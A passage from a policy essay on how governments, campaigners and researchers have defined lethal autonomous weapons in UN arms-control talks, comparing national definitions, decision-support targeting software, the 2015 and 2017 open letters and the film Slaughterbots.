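The chair's summary annexed to that report comes closer to the real worry, that self-learning and self-evolution might enable a machine to "redefine targets". The summary also lists nine descriptions of LAWS that delegations suggested. Only one requires learning, describing a system that assumes "a complex adaptive self-learning mode" once launched or deployed, and another mentions an adaptive system. Few delegations made learning a requirement, but it mattered that France and China were among the states that came to require learning in their definitions.

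The meaning changed again in 2019. Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019) reports that delegates at the March session discussed a list of characteristics that included the absence of a chain of command after deployment, reliability, and the possibility of constraining a system in use. The list also included the ability to "redefine" without human intervention, which meant learning from complex surroundings and making decisions to accomplish the mission. The United Nations summary for that year has a similar list, but describes self-learning and evolution as "the ability to redefine missions or objectives independently".

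Changing aims is different from learning. A spam filter can update itself for years and still only filter spam. A weapon without any machine learning could switch missions because a programmer wrote a rule telling it to. Within two years, the group's papers had used "self-learning" to refer to the source of the training data, to what happens after launch, and to a change of aims. A state could therefore sincerely oppose "self-learning weapons" without other states knowing which of these it opposed.

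One sentence in the 2019 summary also slips from autonomy to AI. It records that some delegations highlighted the "unique nature of LAWS", including their potential for self-learning and the resulting unpredictability, as a new challenge for weapons reviews. Weapons that learn in the field do pose this challenge, but the Harpy does not, because it chooses its own radar target without learning anything.

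Other delegations saw the danger of this. In 2019 many preferred a "technology-neutral approach" that concentrated on the human element in the use of force, and the 2018 report had already noted that technical characteristics alone might not be enough because the technology was changing so fast. The neutral approach eventually won, and the rolling text mentions machine learning in its clause against weapons that change their own mission parameters. That clause concerns what happens after launch, when learning does threaten the review, so it would not affect a drone with a frozen model.

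### Autonomous weapons without AI, and AI without autonomous weapons

The UN's disarmament office now tells the public that an autonomous weapon does not need AI. ICRAC gave an example in 2017, when it asked delegates to imagine a swarm of hobby drones, each carrying a heat sensor and a small explosive and programmed to attack everything at body temperature. The software would be a few lines of rules, and the swarm would kill soldiers, children and cattle. ICRAC called it a "three-dimensional moving minefield". A treaty that covered only AI weapons would not cover this swarm, even though it is much harder to use lawfully than a drone that uses a well-trained model to attack only tanks.

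Conversely, much military AI does not carry out attacks. UNODA gives the example of a computer vision program that highlights notable objects for an operator but cannot respond to them. The US Department of Defense started Project Maven in 2017 to do something similar with drone footage, using machine learning to pick out vehicles and people for analysts. Maven has since grown into a wider system that helps staff find and rank targets, and tools of this sort now also use large language models. A person still approves the target, and under the functional definitions of the ICRC and the United States, this human intervention means the software is not an autonomous weapon.

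The value of human approval as a safeguard varies. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing unnamed intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to score people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. The officers said that they sometimes spent about twenty seconds on a name before authorising a strike. The army denied that it used AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers' account is right, a person intervened before each strike, but it is hard to see what that added.

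Part of the problem is what psychologists call automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement. A working paper that the United Nations (2019) circulated to the GGE, and that drew on an ICRC report, gave three reasons why a supervisor who can stop an autonomous weapon "is not a panacea": automation bias, the supervisor's poor grasp of the situation, and the "moral buffer" that a machine puts between people and their actions. The paper dealt with people supervising weapons, but its argument applies at least as well to an officer approving names on a long list.

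So two systems that use the same trained model can fall on opposite sides of the definition, and the one outside it may do more harm. Lavender still should not be called an autonomous weapon, because the term would then cover any software that influences an attack, including a spreadsheet, and states would again be arguing about what the term means. Even a well-drafted treaty on autonomous weapons will therefore not cover some of the most consequential uses of AI in war.

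### The worry about civilian AI

If the talks are about a technology, limits on it may hurt everyone who uses it. The group's first report reflected this worry. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS finalises report*, the group concluded in 2017 that its work should not hamper civilian research or access to the technology, because intelligent autonomous systems have both civilian and military uses. In 2018 this became a guiding principle, under which neither "discussions" nor any policy measures should hamper progress in, or access to, peaceful uses of "intelligent autonomous technologies". Article 36 observes that the eleven principles of 2019 added only one paragraph to the 2018 set, so this principle did not change.

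Supporters of a ban also wanted to protect peaceful uses of the technology. In 2017 Iraq called for steps towards a prohibition and asked that it spare those uses, according to Reaching Critical Will. Some thought the overlap between military and civilian technology made a ban impossible, and Chile replied that almost all military technology has civilian uses. Acheson reports that Algeria cited the CCW's own ban on blinding lasers, which had not harmed the civilian laser industry. ICRAC made the same point to delegates, saying that people had kept their CD players after the laser ban and would keep their smartphones and self-driving cars if autonomous weapons were banned.

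The comparison is good but imperfect, because a blinding laser is a distinct device, while the software that lets a drone follow a vehicle and dive into it may differ from the software in a filmmaker's drone mainly in what it is connected to. A treaty that relied on inspecting code might therefore extend to civilian firms. A rule about what armed forces may let a weapon do would not, because no civilian product needs to select and attack people. ICRAC made the same distinction, and thought that trying to control the underlying technology would be both futile and misguided.

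It is also hard to find a proposal that would have justified the fear. The United Nations report for 2018 lists the options then before the group, none of which concerned civilian software: a treaty that would either set prohibitions and regulations or ensure human control over critical functions, a political declaration, practical measures such as better weapons reviews, and no new law.

The worry was useful in giving states that feared for their AI industries and states that wanted a broad treaty a rare shared reason to keep AI out of the definition. Sweden warned in 2017 that a technical definition would be a problem because the technology also has civilian uses, which is an argument for defining weapons by function.

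### Decision support and the separate tracks

Keeping AI out of the definition left decision-support systems with no clear place in the talks. In 2018, delegations had already discussed whether their mandate covered "a learning system that offers options", which is a fair description of target-recommending software, and someone also raised the interface between lethal systems and "non-lethal decision support". In 2017, Acheson reports, Switzerland warned that once a state embeds an autonomous weapon in a network, the legal suitability of the older systems in that network may also come into question. The state may never have reviewed those systems, because it did not regard them as weapons.

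Some have since argued that decision-support systems fall within the GGE's mandate after all, because the phrase "emerging technologies in the area of" LAWS covers more than LAWS. SIPRI warns that including them could reopen the question of characterisation and take the group "back to square one". SIPRI's argument seems stronger, given how long the characterisation took. States that are worried about such software can also act without the GGE. The Article 36 duty to review new weapons also covers a new "means or method of warfare", and a state could decide that this includes software that picks targets.

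Meanwhile, discussion of military AI in general moved to other forums. In 2023 the Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM), which admits companies, academics and campaigners as well as governments, and the United States launched a voluntary political declaration on military AI. South Korea hosted the second summit in September 2024. That autumn, with China abstaining, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted a resolution on responsible AI in the military domain, separate from its resolutions on autonomous weapons.

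These tracks cover decision support, logistics, intelligence and many other uses that the GGE leaves out, but neither has produced binding rules. REAIM has no authority to make law, as SIPRI notes, and its support has shrunk. About sixty countries, including the United States, endorsed the 2024 summit's document. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did. The General Assembly followed its first resolution on military AI with another in late 2025, which provided for informal exchanges among states in Geneva during 2026.

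If anything, this division came from clearing up the confusion between autonomy and AI, not from the confusion itself, since a group that still treated LAWS as "military AI" would have had to deal with Lavender. The division does create an odd boundary, however. A drone that finds vehicles with a frozen model and asks its operator to approve each strike falls under the voluntary principles on military AI. If the operator can switch off the approval request, the same drone, with the same weights, becomes a matter for the GGE.

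## Weapons that understand orders or evolve

Several governments in Geneva defined autonomous weapons by abilities that no weapon had. The machine would have to understand its commander's purpose, fight with no link to a human, or learn beyond what its makers expected. In November 2017 a Chinese delegate remarked that some in the GGE were talking about unicorns and others about zebras and donkeys. The following April, Pytlak (2018) reported in *Still in pursuit of the unizonk* that states still sometimes talked past one another. That same week China proposed a definition that itself seemed to describe a weapon that did not exist.

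### The commander's intent

The British definition is older than the Geneva talks. Air University traces it to 2011, when the Ministry of Defence described autonomous systems as able to understand "higher level intent and direction". The ministry kept this idea in its later doctrine on unmanned aircraft. Under that doctrine, an autonomous system uses its understanding and its view of its surroundings to work out how to bring about a desired state. It can choose between courses of action without depending on human oversight.

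Britain's standard is demanding. In a 2016 statement to the CCW's experts, which Taddeo and Blanchard reprint, it said that the machine would have to appreciate what a commander intends "and perhaps more importantly why". Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy a bridge so that an enemy column cannot cross, and the column turns back while the drone is in the air. A weapon that only follows instructions would still destroy the bridge, while one that met the British standard would know why the commander wanted it destroyed and would call off the attack.

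Britain added that a person might still be present, so human supervision does not make a weapon less autonomous under its definition. The ICRC and American definitions instead depend on whether a weapon acts without human intervention.

This wording brought general AI into an official state position, though the ministry did not use the term. A machine that grasped the purpose behind any order would need to know about far more than targets, and Air University's survey concludes that the wording "bleeds into the field of general artificial intelligence". UNIDIR predicted in 2017 that AI would not be able to recognise intent robustly for some time, and Taddeo and Blanchard wrote in 2022 that machines were very unlikely ever to gain such abilities. These forecasts have held up poorly, since today's general-purpose models handle loosely worded instructions and often infer the purpose behind them,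 although people disagree about whether this counts as understanding.

UNIDIR also objected that it was unclear how anyone would test whether a weapon "understands", and this objection has held up better. A reviewer could check that the drone turns back when the column does, but the drone might only be following a rule a programmer wrote for that case.

The doctrine contrasted autonomous systems with automated ones, which follow predefined rules and so behave predictably. This leaves a large gap between the two categories. A drone with a trained image classifier does not follow rules that anyone wrote down, and its makers cannot predict all its mistakes, but it does not understand its commander's intent. UNIDIR could not tell whether the British would count such a system's training as "defined rules". The ministry conceded in a 2018 concept note that there was no "clear, definable and universally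 agreed boundary" between automation and autonomy.

Britain nevertheless concluded from its definition that LAWS "do not, and may never, exist" and that existing highly automated weapons should stay out of the discussion, a position quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *Keeping Control* (2021). Britain knew that some of those weapons find their own targets. According to UNIDIR, it had described defences such as Phalanx as exceptions to its policy that people always make the decision to acquire a target.

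### No link and no recall

In a 2016 working paper, France defined LAWS as fully autonomous systems that "do not currently exist". They would operate under a "total absence of human supervision", meaning no communication or control link with the military chain of command. They would move, adapt to their surroundings, choose targets and fire without human validation.

France also thought a fully autonomous weapon would "most likely possess self-learning capabilities". It reasoned that nobody could program a machine in advance for every situation in a war, especially in a city, so a machine that fought alone would have to learn. The machine might then select targets by criteria its programmers had never set, which would make it unpredictable. France added that full autonomy contradicts a commander's need for situational awareness and operational control. If these arguments are right, a sensible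 army would not want such a weapon.

UNIDIR found several weak steps in the argument. Engineers can freeze a model before deployment, so learning in the field is a design choice. A classifier trained only on tanks and lorries also cannot add a new class of target. If a weapon using that classifier attacks a tractor, it does so because the classifier has misidentified the tractor as a tank, not because the weapon has a new aim.

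The condition about links also gives odd results. Fire-and-forget missiles already need no supervision after launch, so the absence of supervision alone cannot distinguish future weapons from existing ones. A drone that hunted by itself for six hours and sent one message home would apparently not qualify under the French test, because it had a link.

In April 2018 Stop Killer Robots (2018) complained to the French government about its argument against a treaty, which was that it "cannot ban something that does not exist". The campaign also pointed out that France had promised not to deploy such weapons "unless they can comply with international humanitarian law". That promise is strange because, on France's account, no commander could control such a weapon.

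The Dutch definition of 2017 requires much less of the machine, which does not have to learn or understand anything. It covers a weapon that selects and engages targets matching predefined criteria without human intervention, after a person has deployed it "on the understanding that an attack, once launched, cannot be stopped". Except for the condition about stopping, it is close to the ICRC definition.

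UNIDIR thought this condition might leave very few weapons, such as swarms or unmanned submarines without communications. How many it leaves depends on what "attack" means. If the attack is a loitering munition's whole flight, the condition excludes any munition that its crew can recall. If it is only the final dive, the condition excludes far fewer, because hardly anyone can stop a munition in its last second.

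The Dutch government did not need a narrow definition to protect such weapons, because it believed that people could keep meaningful human control in the "wider loop" by choosing the target criteria, weapon, time and place, and by estimating the harm to civilians beforehand. As long as people had done that work, it held, even a weapon that picked its own targets and could not be stopped raised no additional ethical issues. UNIDIR objected that the technology does not guarantee that people will keep doing this work. The F-35 fighter, for instance, could already do some of its own damage assessment.

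### Learning and self-awareness

Germany's defence ministry wrote a definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems in 2014 that was still in force in 2019. The physicist Altmann (2019) quoted it in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme zum Thema „Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems“*, written evidence to a subcommittee of the German Bundestag. The definition covered weapons intended primarily to use lethal force only against people. The weapon also had to perceive its surroundings and its own internal state, assess the situation, decide, act rationally, evaluate the result and learn from it, all without any human influence or control.

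The German statement to the GGE in April 2018 went further, calling the ability to learn and develop "self-awareness" an indispensable attribute for defining a function or a weapon as autonomous. Most readers would take "self-awareness" to mean something like consciousness. The drafters may have meant only that a machine monitors its own condition, which is how engineers sometimes use the word. The 2014 text had mentioned perceiving an internal state, which any drone does when it checks its battery. But this reading fits poorly with the 2018 wording, which paired self-awareness with learning and described it as something a machine develops.

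Altmann took the word in its ordinary sense and concluded that Germany had postponed the arrival of LAWS indefinitely. He expected armed forces to field many weapons within five to ten years that could select and attack targets without learning or being self-aware. He thought these were the weapons that endangered humanitarian law and would destabilise relations between rival armies. He also objected to covering only weapons aimed at people, since a weapon that attacks vehicles kills whoever is inside. He recommended the ICRC definition, with an explicit exception for close-range defences.

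Germany dropped the learning and self-awareness requirements from the wording it gave the GGE's chair in 2020. It now described LAWS as weapons that "completely exclude the human factor from decisions about their employment". This is still a very high threshold. On a literal reading, it excludes the Harpy, because a person decides to launch each one.

According to *Diplomats vs. Robots* (Rubner, 2020), Germany's governing coalition had promised to work for a worldwide condemnation of autonomous weapons beyond human control. Every party in parliament broadly agreed with this goal, but they disagreed on which weapons it covered and on whether Germany should seek a treaty.

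### Five features at once

In *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016), China called the definition of LAWS the "precondition and basis" for discussing anything else. It dismissed "meaningful human control" as vague and supported a binding protocol on the use of LAWS, modelled on the ban on blinding lasers.

China supplied its own definition in April 2018, consisting of five basic characteristics:

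- The weapon carries a sufficient lethal payload.
- It acts without human intervention or control during the entire process of executing a task.
- Nobody can terminate it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It evolves, learning from its surroundings and expanding its functions "in a way exceeding human expectations".

Each feature reduces the number of weapons the definition covers. Air University observes that China did not define "task," so a weapon might have to operate without human control for only a single shot or for an entire mission. The requirement that it must be impossible to stop excludes any weapon with an off switch. The fourth feature is especially strange because humanitarian law already prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a lawful target.

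Kania (2018), in *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, compared the list with the Chinese military's dictionary, which in 2011 defined an AI weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. Such a weapon would fall outside the diplomats' definition if it could tell soldiers from civilians or if its operators could shut it down.

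On 13 April 2018 the Chinese delegation announced that it wanted a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Stop Killer Robots (2018) recorded that the delegation told campaigners the ban would not cover development or production. Kania reports that on the same day the Chinese air force published details of a competition for fully autonomous drone swarms.

China used the same five features in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), but to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which states could prohibit. "Acceptable" weapons could be highly autonomous as long as they remained under human control and people could suspend them at any time. Each country would decide on its own measures for acceptable weapons.

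Some weapons fall into neither category. A weapon that hunts only tanks, never learns, and cannot be called back would not count as acceptable, because nobody can suspend it. But it has only three of the five features, so it would also fall outside the prohibition China proposed for weapons with all five.

### Four weapons under five definitions

To make the differences easier to see, the table applies five definitions to the same weapons: the ICRC's broad definition (2016), the Dutch (2017) and French (2016) definitions, the one in British doctrine, and the Chinese list (2018). The third weapon is a drone whose operator normally approves each strike. If jamming cuts the link, its image classifier, which no longer learns, finds a target and the drone attacks by itself. The fourth weapon is hypothetical.

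| Weapon | ICRC | Dutch | French | British | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Yes | No: the crew can stop it | No: the crew supervise it | No: it follows preset rules | No: the crew can stop it |
| Harpy | Yes | Yes, if the crew cannot call it off | No: an existing automatic weapon | No: it follows preset rules | No: it attacks only radars and does not learn |
| Drone with a frozen classifier that attacks after losing its link | Yes | Only if the crew launched it expecting to lose the link | Probably not: it had a link and does not learn | No: it does not understand intent | No: it does not learn |
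| Imagined weapon that learns in use and cannot be recalled | Yes | Yes, while its targets match the preset criteria | Yes, if it has no link at all | No, unless it also understands intent | Only if it also kills indiscriminately and outgrows expectations |

All four weapons in the table count as autonomous under the ICRC definition, but none does under the British doctrine. Even the imagined weapon, which learns in the field and cannot be recalled, does not qualify under the British doctrine if it does not understand its commander's purpose. Germany's 2018 wording would also exclude all four, because none is self-aware.

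Whether a weapon counts as autonomous under the Dutch definition depends on details that have little to do with how dangerous it is. The definition refers to the understanding on which the crew deployed the weapon, so the drone with the broken link counts only if its crew expected the link to fail. The learning weapon becomes most alarming when it learns to attack targets outside its original criteria, but at that point the definition no longer covers it.

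The drone is the most important case in the table. It needs no futuristic technology, and jamming gives armed forces a strong reason to build it, but only the ICRC definition clearly covers it.

Delegations had the elements of this comparison in April 2018. The Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS's *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018) lists the self-learning weapon alongside a system outside the chain of command and one that understands higher-level intent. Delegations also discussed whether the talks should cover weapons with a manual override at all. The summary then suggests leaving the stop button, self-learning, lethality and the existence of LAWS for later. Most of the differences between the columns depend on those points. At the same meeting, ICRAC (2018) urged delegates not to chase definitions "down the rabbit hole of AI" and to return to more urgent issues.

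### A pledge that costs nothing

If a state defines autonomous weapons as something nobody can build, it can renounce them without giving anything up. In 2018 the campaign group Article 36 made this criticism of Britain, which had said it had no plans to develop or acquire LAWS. Article 36 replied that such statements "could appear progressive without actually applying any constraint" on increasingly autonomous weapons. Acheson (2016), in *What we talk about when we talk about autonomous weapons*, had already suspected some delegations of seeking a definition "so futuristic as to be implausible", which would never affect weapons they might contemplate.

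Taddeo and Blanchard developed the argument in their study of twelve definitions from nine states, the US Department of Defense, the ICRC and NATO. They thought futuristic definitions did harm by drawing attention away from the problems of existing weapons and by making any promise to ban autonomous weapons meaningless. They noted that weapons below the British threshold either fall into a grey area or are classed as "automatic", a familiar category in which nobody examines the new problems they raise.

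They also criticised definitions, such as the French one, that confuse autonomy with lack of control. Separating the two is a way to answer governments that refuse to discuss rules until fully autonomous weapons exist. Russia, for example, argued in 2017 that humanity's understanding of LAWS was still too approximate to justify preventive restrictions.

Taddeo and Blanchard's alternative to these definitions is less convincing. They defined an autonomous weapon as an artificial agent that can change its own internal states to pursue a goal, and can "identify, select or attack" a target without another agent intervening. The word "or" makes this very broad. A missile that steers itself to a tank chosen by a gunner seems to qualify, because it attacks without intervention. They faulted the American and ICRC definitions for not mentioning adaptation, but in their own definition a weapon only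 "may" be able to adapt, so mentioning adaptation does not extend the definition to any more weapons.

Their study also shows that the dates of the documents can change the result of a comparison. They found that only the French and Chinese definitions stressed learning, which is correct for the twelve texts in their table. The table uses Germany's 2020 wording, but Germany's 2018 statement also stressed learning, so using it would have added a third country.

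The table of weapons supports the critics on what these definitions leave out, but the complaint about bans that require no sacrifice does not apply equally to all five countries. It fits China, which proposed a ban. Kania thought that banning weapons with the five features could be symbolic, while implicitly legitimising autonomous weapons that lacked them. The complaint also fits Germany's foreign minister, Heiko Maas, who in September 2018 asked the UN General Assembly to support "our initiative" to outlaw fully autonomous weapons. Altmann could not tell which initiative Maas meant, since Germany had not been calling for a ban in Geneva.

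Britain and France, by contrast, rejected any new treaty in April 2018. They took the high threshold to mean that there was nothing to ban yet. The Netherlands opposed a moratorium because it considered AI that also has civilian uses difficult to regulate.

### Other explanations

The critics were mostly cautious about attributing motives. Acheson wrote that states "appear to wish" to define autonomous weapons away, and Kania offered her account of Chinese strategy as a possibility worth considering. Several more innocent explanations also fit the same documents.

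The simplest explanation is that governments wanted to distinguish automatic machines from autonomous ones. The British definition dates from 2011, when nobody was negotiating about autonomous weapons, so the ministry can hardly have written it to escape a treaty. It was guidance for people who operate unmanned aircraft, who have good reason to care whether a machine's next action is predictable. NATO's glossary similarly distinguishes systems that follow predetermined rules from systems that decide how to reach a goal. This explains where the British wording came from, but not why Britain kept using it in Geneva after critics had pointed out what it excluded.

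Governments may also have wanted to protect weapons they considered lawful. In April 2018 Russia objected to including existing highly automated systems, and said that even those were always under human control. Italy also wanted to leave aside existing weapons governed by preset rules. UNIDIR suspected that governments feared for their present arsenals. That motive is self-interested but not dishonest, because a navy that relies on Phalanx to protect its sailors can reasonably object to seeing it on a list of suspect weapons.

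Some governments probably did regard the uncontrollable weapon as the real danger. Kania thought China's military was unlikely to release fully autonomous killer robots, because leaders in its command culture insist on central control and hesitate to trust even human subordinates with much discretion. France likewise saw a weapon with no link to its commander as useless. A state can sincerely condemn a weapon it would never want and still give up nothing by doing so. The texts therefore cannot show whether sincerity or calculation came first. UNIDIR expected both opponents and supporters of autonomous weapons to look for definitions that served their aims, and that warning applies to broad definitions too.

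Governments' later actions are somewhat better evidence. If governments had proposed the narrow definitions only to avoid regulation, they would probably have resisted rules for everything below the threshold. Some of them came to support such rules.

In its *Possible consensus recommendations in relation to the clarification, consideration and development* (2021), France still insisted that a future framework should exclude automated systems. But it now separated "fully" autonomous weapons from the rest because armed forces would add autonomy gradually. War on the Rocks reports that France's defence ethics committee similarly reserved the name LAWS for weapons that can change their own rules of operation beyond a set framework and act without any human military assessment of the situation. By 2024 France supported a two-tier legal instrument, possibly a new CCW protocol, that would prohibit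 some autonomous weapons and regulate the others (France, 2024).

Germany reached a similar position. *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026), the German government's answer to questions from members of parliament, distinguished weapons with automated functions, weapons with autonomous functions under human control, and fully autonomous weapons beyond human control. The government supported a ban on the last group and international rules for systems with autonomous functions.

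The high threshold thus survived, but states now used it to define which weapons they would prohibit, rather than which they would discuss at all. Critics can still say that the prohibition would cover little or nothing that anyone plans to build. How much that matters depends on the rules for weapons below the threshold. France and Germany wanted those rules to be international, while China left them to each country.

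### The dispute in Parliament

In 2018 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence called the British government's definition "out of step" because it focused on whether the machine understood intentions, while Britain's partners looked at whether a person intervened. Britain also adopted NATO's definition of an autonomous system, which does not mention understanding a commander's intent. But Taddeo and Blanchard found that it did not withdraw its earlier definitions, so it had several with different requirements.

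In December 2023 another Lords committee, on AI in weapon systems, criticised Britain for having no operational definition of autonomous weapons at all. The committee thought this made it harder to set meaningful policy and take a full part in international talks. It saw no good reason why Britain could not follow other states in adopting a flexible definition that was not tied to a particular technology. It proposed calling a weapon "fully" autonomous if, once activated, it could identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further intervention by an operator. A "partially" autonomous weapon would have some decision-making autonomy in functions such as identification or engagement.

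Two months later, in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), the UK government declined for the time being to adopt "an official or operative definition". It accepted that definitions can help policymaking, but argued that people in the debate tend to treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain systems. It called this "a threat to UK Defence interests, and at the worst possible time", given Russia's war in Ukraine.

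The government also objected that the proposed definition, based on what a weapon *can* do, ignored the controls people apply to it. A drone might therefore fall under a ban because of its "underlying system potential" even if its operators had locked off its autonomous mode. It argued too that humanitarian law already prohibits the irresponsible uses that worried the committee, and that hostile states would use legal instruments to constrain British research while ignoring the rules themselves.

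The fear about a treaty had some basis, because the GGE's rolling text later combined a characterisation of LAWS with proposed restrictions. The objection about potential also had merit, as the Kargu-2 showed. But the United States had used a similar definition since 2012 without accepting a ban, and it handled difficult cases through exemptions and senior review. The Lords had asked for an operational definition of this kind, and the government did not explain why the American solution would not work for Britain.

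The response is unusually direct evidence that in 2024 the government avoided a functional definition partly because of what one might lead to in treaty negotiations. It cannot show what the drafters of 2011 were thinking, or why Britain defended their wording in 2016. The government had also changed its language since it told other states that LAWS might never exist. It agreed with the Lords that service personnel would need proper training before they operated or commanded autonomous weapons.

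## Killer robots, science fiction and warnings about superintelligence

Like governments, campaigners described autonomous weapons as a future technology. On 19 November 2012, two days before the US Department of Defense issued its first directive on autonomy, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity: The Case Against Killer Robots*. The report asked states to ban fully autonomous weapons by treaty before anyone had built them, and noted that some experts expected them within 20 to 30 years.

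Human Rights Watch sorted robotic weapons by how much humans are involved. With a human "in the loop", the weapon attacks only on command, and with a human "on the loop", it attacks on its own while a person watches and can override it. Human Rights Watch called a weapon fully autonomous if it needed no human at all, or if the supervisor could do so little that the supervision hardly counted. This is close to a functional definition. But it treated Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, as steps toward full autonomy, and so concluded that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. France said much the same in 2016. Human Rights Watch used the claim to argue for banning the weapons early, while France used it to argue that there was nothing to ban.

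The best-known example in *Losing Humanity* is a frightened mother who runs towards a soldier, shouting at her two children to stop playing with toy guns. A human soldier would understand her fear and the children's game, but a fully autonomous weapon might register only a person running at it and two armed individuals. The danger in this example comes from a machine that understands too little. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic considered whether "strong AI" might one day give machines the understanding they lack, but doubted it. They also thought that even a machine with human-like cognition would lack compassion.

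Warnings about superintelligence instead concern a machine that understands a great deal, pursues the wrong goal and is too capable for anyone to stop. The phrase "killer robot" and pictures of the Terminator fit both machines.

In April 2013 Human Rights Watch and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London. Its members kept to the concerns of *Losing Humanity*. Human Rights Watch (2018) told the GGE that fully autonomous weapons raised legal, moral, technical, accountability and security problems. The list did not include machines with aims of their own. The campaigners were less careful with terminology. Human Rights Watch wrote the same year that fully autonomous weapons were "also known as 'killer robots' and lethal autonomous weapons systems", which treated a category it had defined, a slogan and an undefined diplomatic term as synonyms.

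### The open letters of 2015 and 2017

The Future of Life Institute was founded to reduce the risks of powerful technologies, especially AI. In July 2015, at a large AI conference in Buenos Aires, it released an open letter from AI and robotics researchers. More than a thousand researchers had signed it, along with Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Hawking had told the BBC seven months earlier that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and Musk had compared developing AI to summoning a demon. Stuart Russell, who had briefed the CCW's experts that spring and also wrote about the risks of superintelligence, signed the letter too.

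The signatories described an armed quadcopter that could "search for and eliminate people meeting certain pre-defined criteria". Readers who knew their names might have expected a letter about machines that escape their makers. The signatories defined autonomous weapons as ones that select and engage targets without human intervention, and excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones because people make all the targeting decisions for those. They thought armed forces could deploy autonomous weapons "within years, not decades". Five years later fighters in Libya had the Kargu-2, a quadcopter, though nobody has established that one attacked there without a pilot.

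They argued that autonomous weapons would be cheap because, unlike nuclear weapons, they would not need rare materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them. The weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and reach terrorists, dictators, and warlords bent on ethnic cleansing. In each of these cases the weapon does what its owner wants. The argument would be weaker if the weapons required general AI, because such machines would presumably be hard to build and slow to reach the black market.

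The list of signatories also counts against reading the letter as a warning about superintelligence. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, signed it, although he has long dismissed the fear that AI will take over. People who disagreed about superintelligence could agree on the letter because its argument did not depend on whether superintelligence was a threat.

The letter defines autonomous weapons by what they do, but then blurs autonomy and AI by warning of a "global AI arms race" and of "AI weapons". A state can race to build AI for logistics or intelligence without letting any weapon choose a target, and it can field autonomous weapons that use no AI, such as a swarm of heat-seeking drones. The signatories asked for a ban narrower than either phrase suggests, covering only "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The word "offensive" exempts defensive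 systems such as Phalanx, and nobody had defined "meaningful human control".

The 2017 letter came from 116 founders of robotics and AI companies in 26 countries, including Musk. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, released it that August at the same conference series, and the Future of Life Institute published it. The founders addressed it to the parties to the CCW, welcomed the choice of Gill as chair of the GGE, and regretted that the group's first meeting had been cancelled because of unpaid dues.

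This letter is shorter and vaguer, and it does not define the weapons. The founders wrote that wars would be fought "at timescales faster than humans can comprehend", that despots and terrorists would use the weapons against innocent people, and that hackers might make them "behave in undesirable ways". The last warning comes closest to describing a machine out of control, but the cause is a human intruder. The founders also wrote of a "Pandora's box", an image that readers could interpret as they liked. Newspapers reported that the founders wanted a ban on killer robots, but the word "ban" is not in the letter. The founders asked the parties to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers".

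So neither letter rests on general AI. Any confusion probably arose because a single organisation worked on both subjects, with some of the same supporters, and ten years later organised a statement about superintelligence itself. In *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons*, Conn (2016) wrote on the institute's website that for the public the phrase "triggers images of the Terminator". She then used the American functional definition. The article was part of a series on the institute's AI safety grants, which Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project had funded.

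Critics did interpret the letters as warnings about the robots seen in films. In *Debating in Hi-Def*, Field (2019), a Marine Corps lawyer who thought the call for a ban misguided, described rebellious machines in films and wrote that "this same portrayal" underlies the arguments of well-regarded opponents of autonomous weapons. He cited the 2015 letter as his example, but it does not support him, because the quadcopters it describes do not rebel.

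Field's other criticism is better. He thought that people on both sides refused to treat a weapon as a moral agent but then did so by describing its actions as independent decisions. He argued that they were "often actually debating different points". Campaigners do describe weapons as making decisions, as Heyns did, and this language invites comparison with the Terminator.

### *Slaughterbots*

In November 2017, as the GGE held its first meeting, Russell and the Future of Life Institute released a short film called *Slaughterbots*, and campaigners showed it to delegates in Geneva. In the film, palm-sized drones carry a small explosive charge and use face recognition to find their victims. Unknown attackers release them to kill politicians and then students. Russell says at the end that the film only combines and shrinks existing technologies.

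*Slaughterbots* is science fiction, but the AI in it is narrow. The drones recognise faces, dodge obstacles and explode. They make no plans, and the horror comes from whoever programmed the list of names. Bareis and Bächle, in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, group the film with HAL 9000, the Terminator and Hitchcock's *The Birds* as portrayals of destructive machinery. These images may well affect audiences in the same way, but they raise different problems for arms control. HAL turns on his crew, and a treaty that kept weapons under their users' control would address that danger. It would do much less about the slaughterbots, which are entirely under their users' control. For those, states would need rules on what anyone may build, sell or program a weapon to look for.

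### How delegations used the imagery

At the GGE's session of 15 November 2017, the United States said that uncontrollable weapons or machines were not a realistic issue for the CCW, according to a summary by Acheson that may not give the exact words. At the meeting of the CCW's parties a week later, Yaron (2017), speaking for Israel, hoped that future talks would proceed "in a realistic manner while avoiding apocalyptic scenarios". Neither delegation named a film, but it is clear enough that both wanted to keep science fiction scenarios out of the talks.

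Heather Roff, a researcher whom Conn interviewed, described the "Empty Hangar Problem", an example she credited to the British defence ministry. Nobody expects to walk into a hangar and find that the autonomous aircraft has decided by itself to go to war. Roff had compiled a database of 284 weapon systems from the five largest arms exporters, coding each for about 20 capabilities such as navigation, homing and firing. Most "smart" weapons scored high on moving by themselves and on finding targets, but few if any scored high on what she called self-determination, which covers setting goals and planning. This is decent evidence that rebellious machines were not the problem the CCW had to address.

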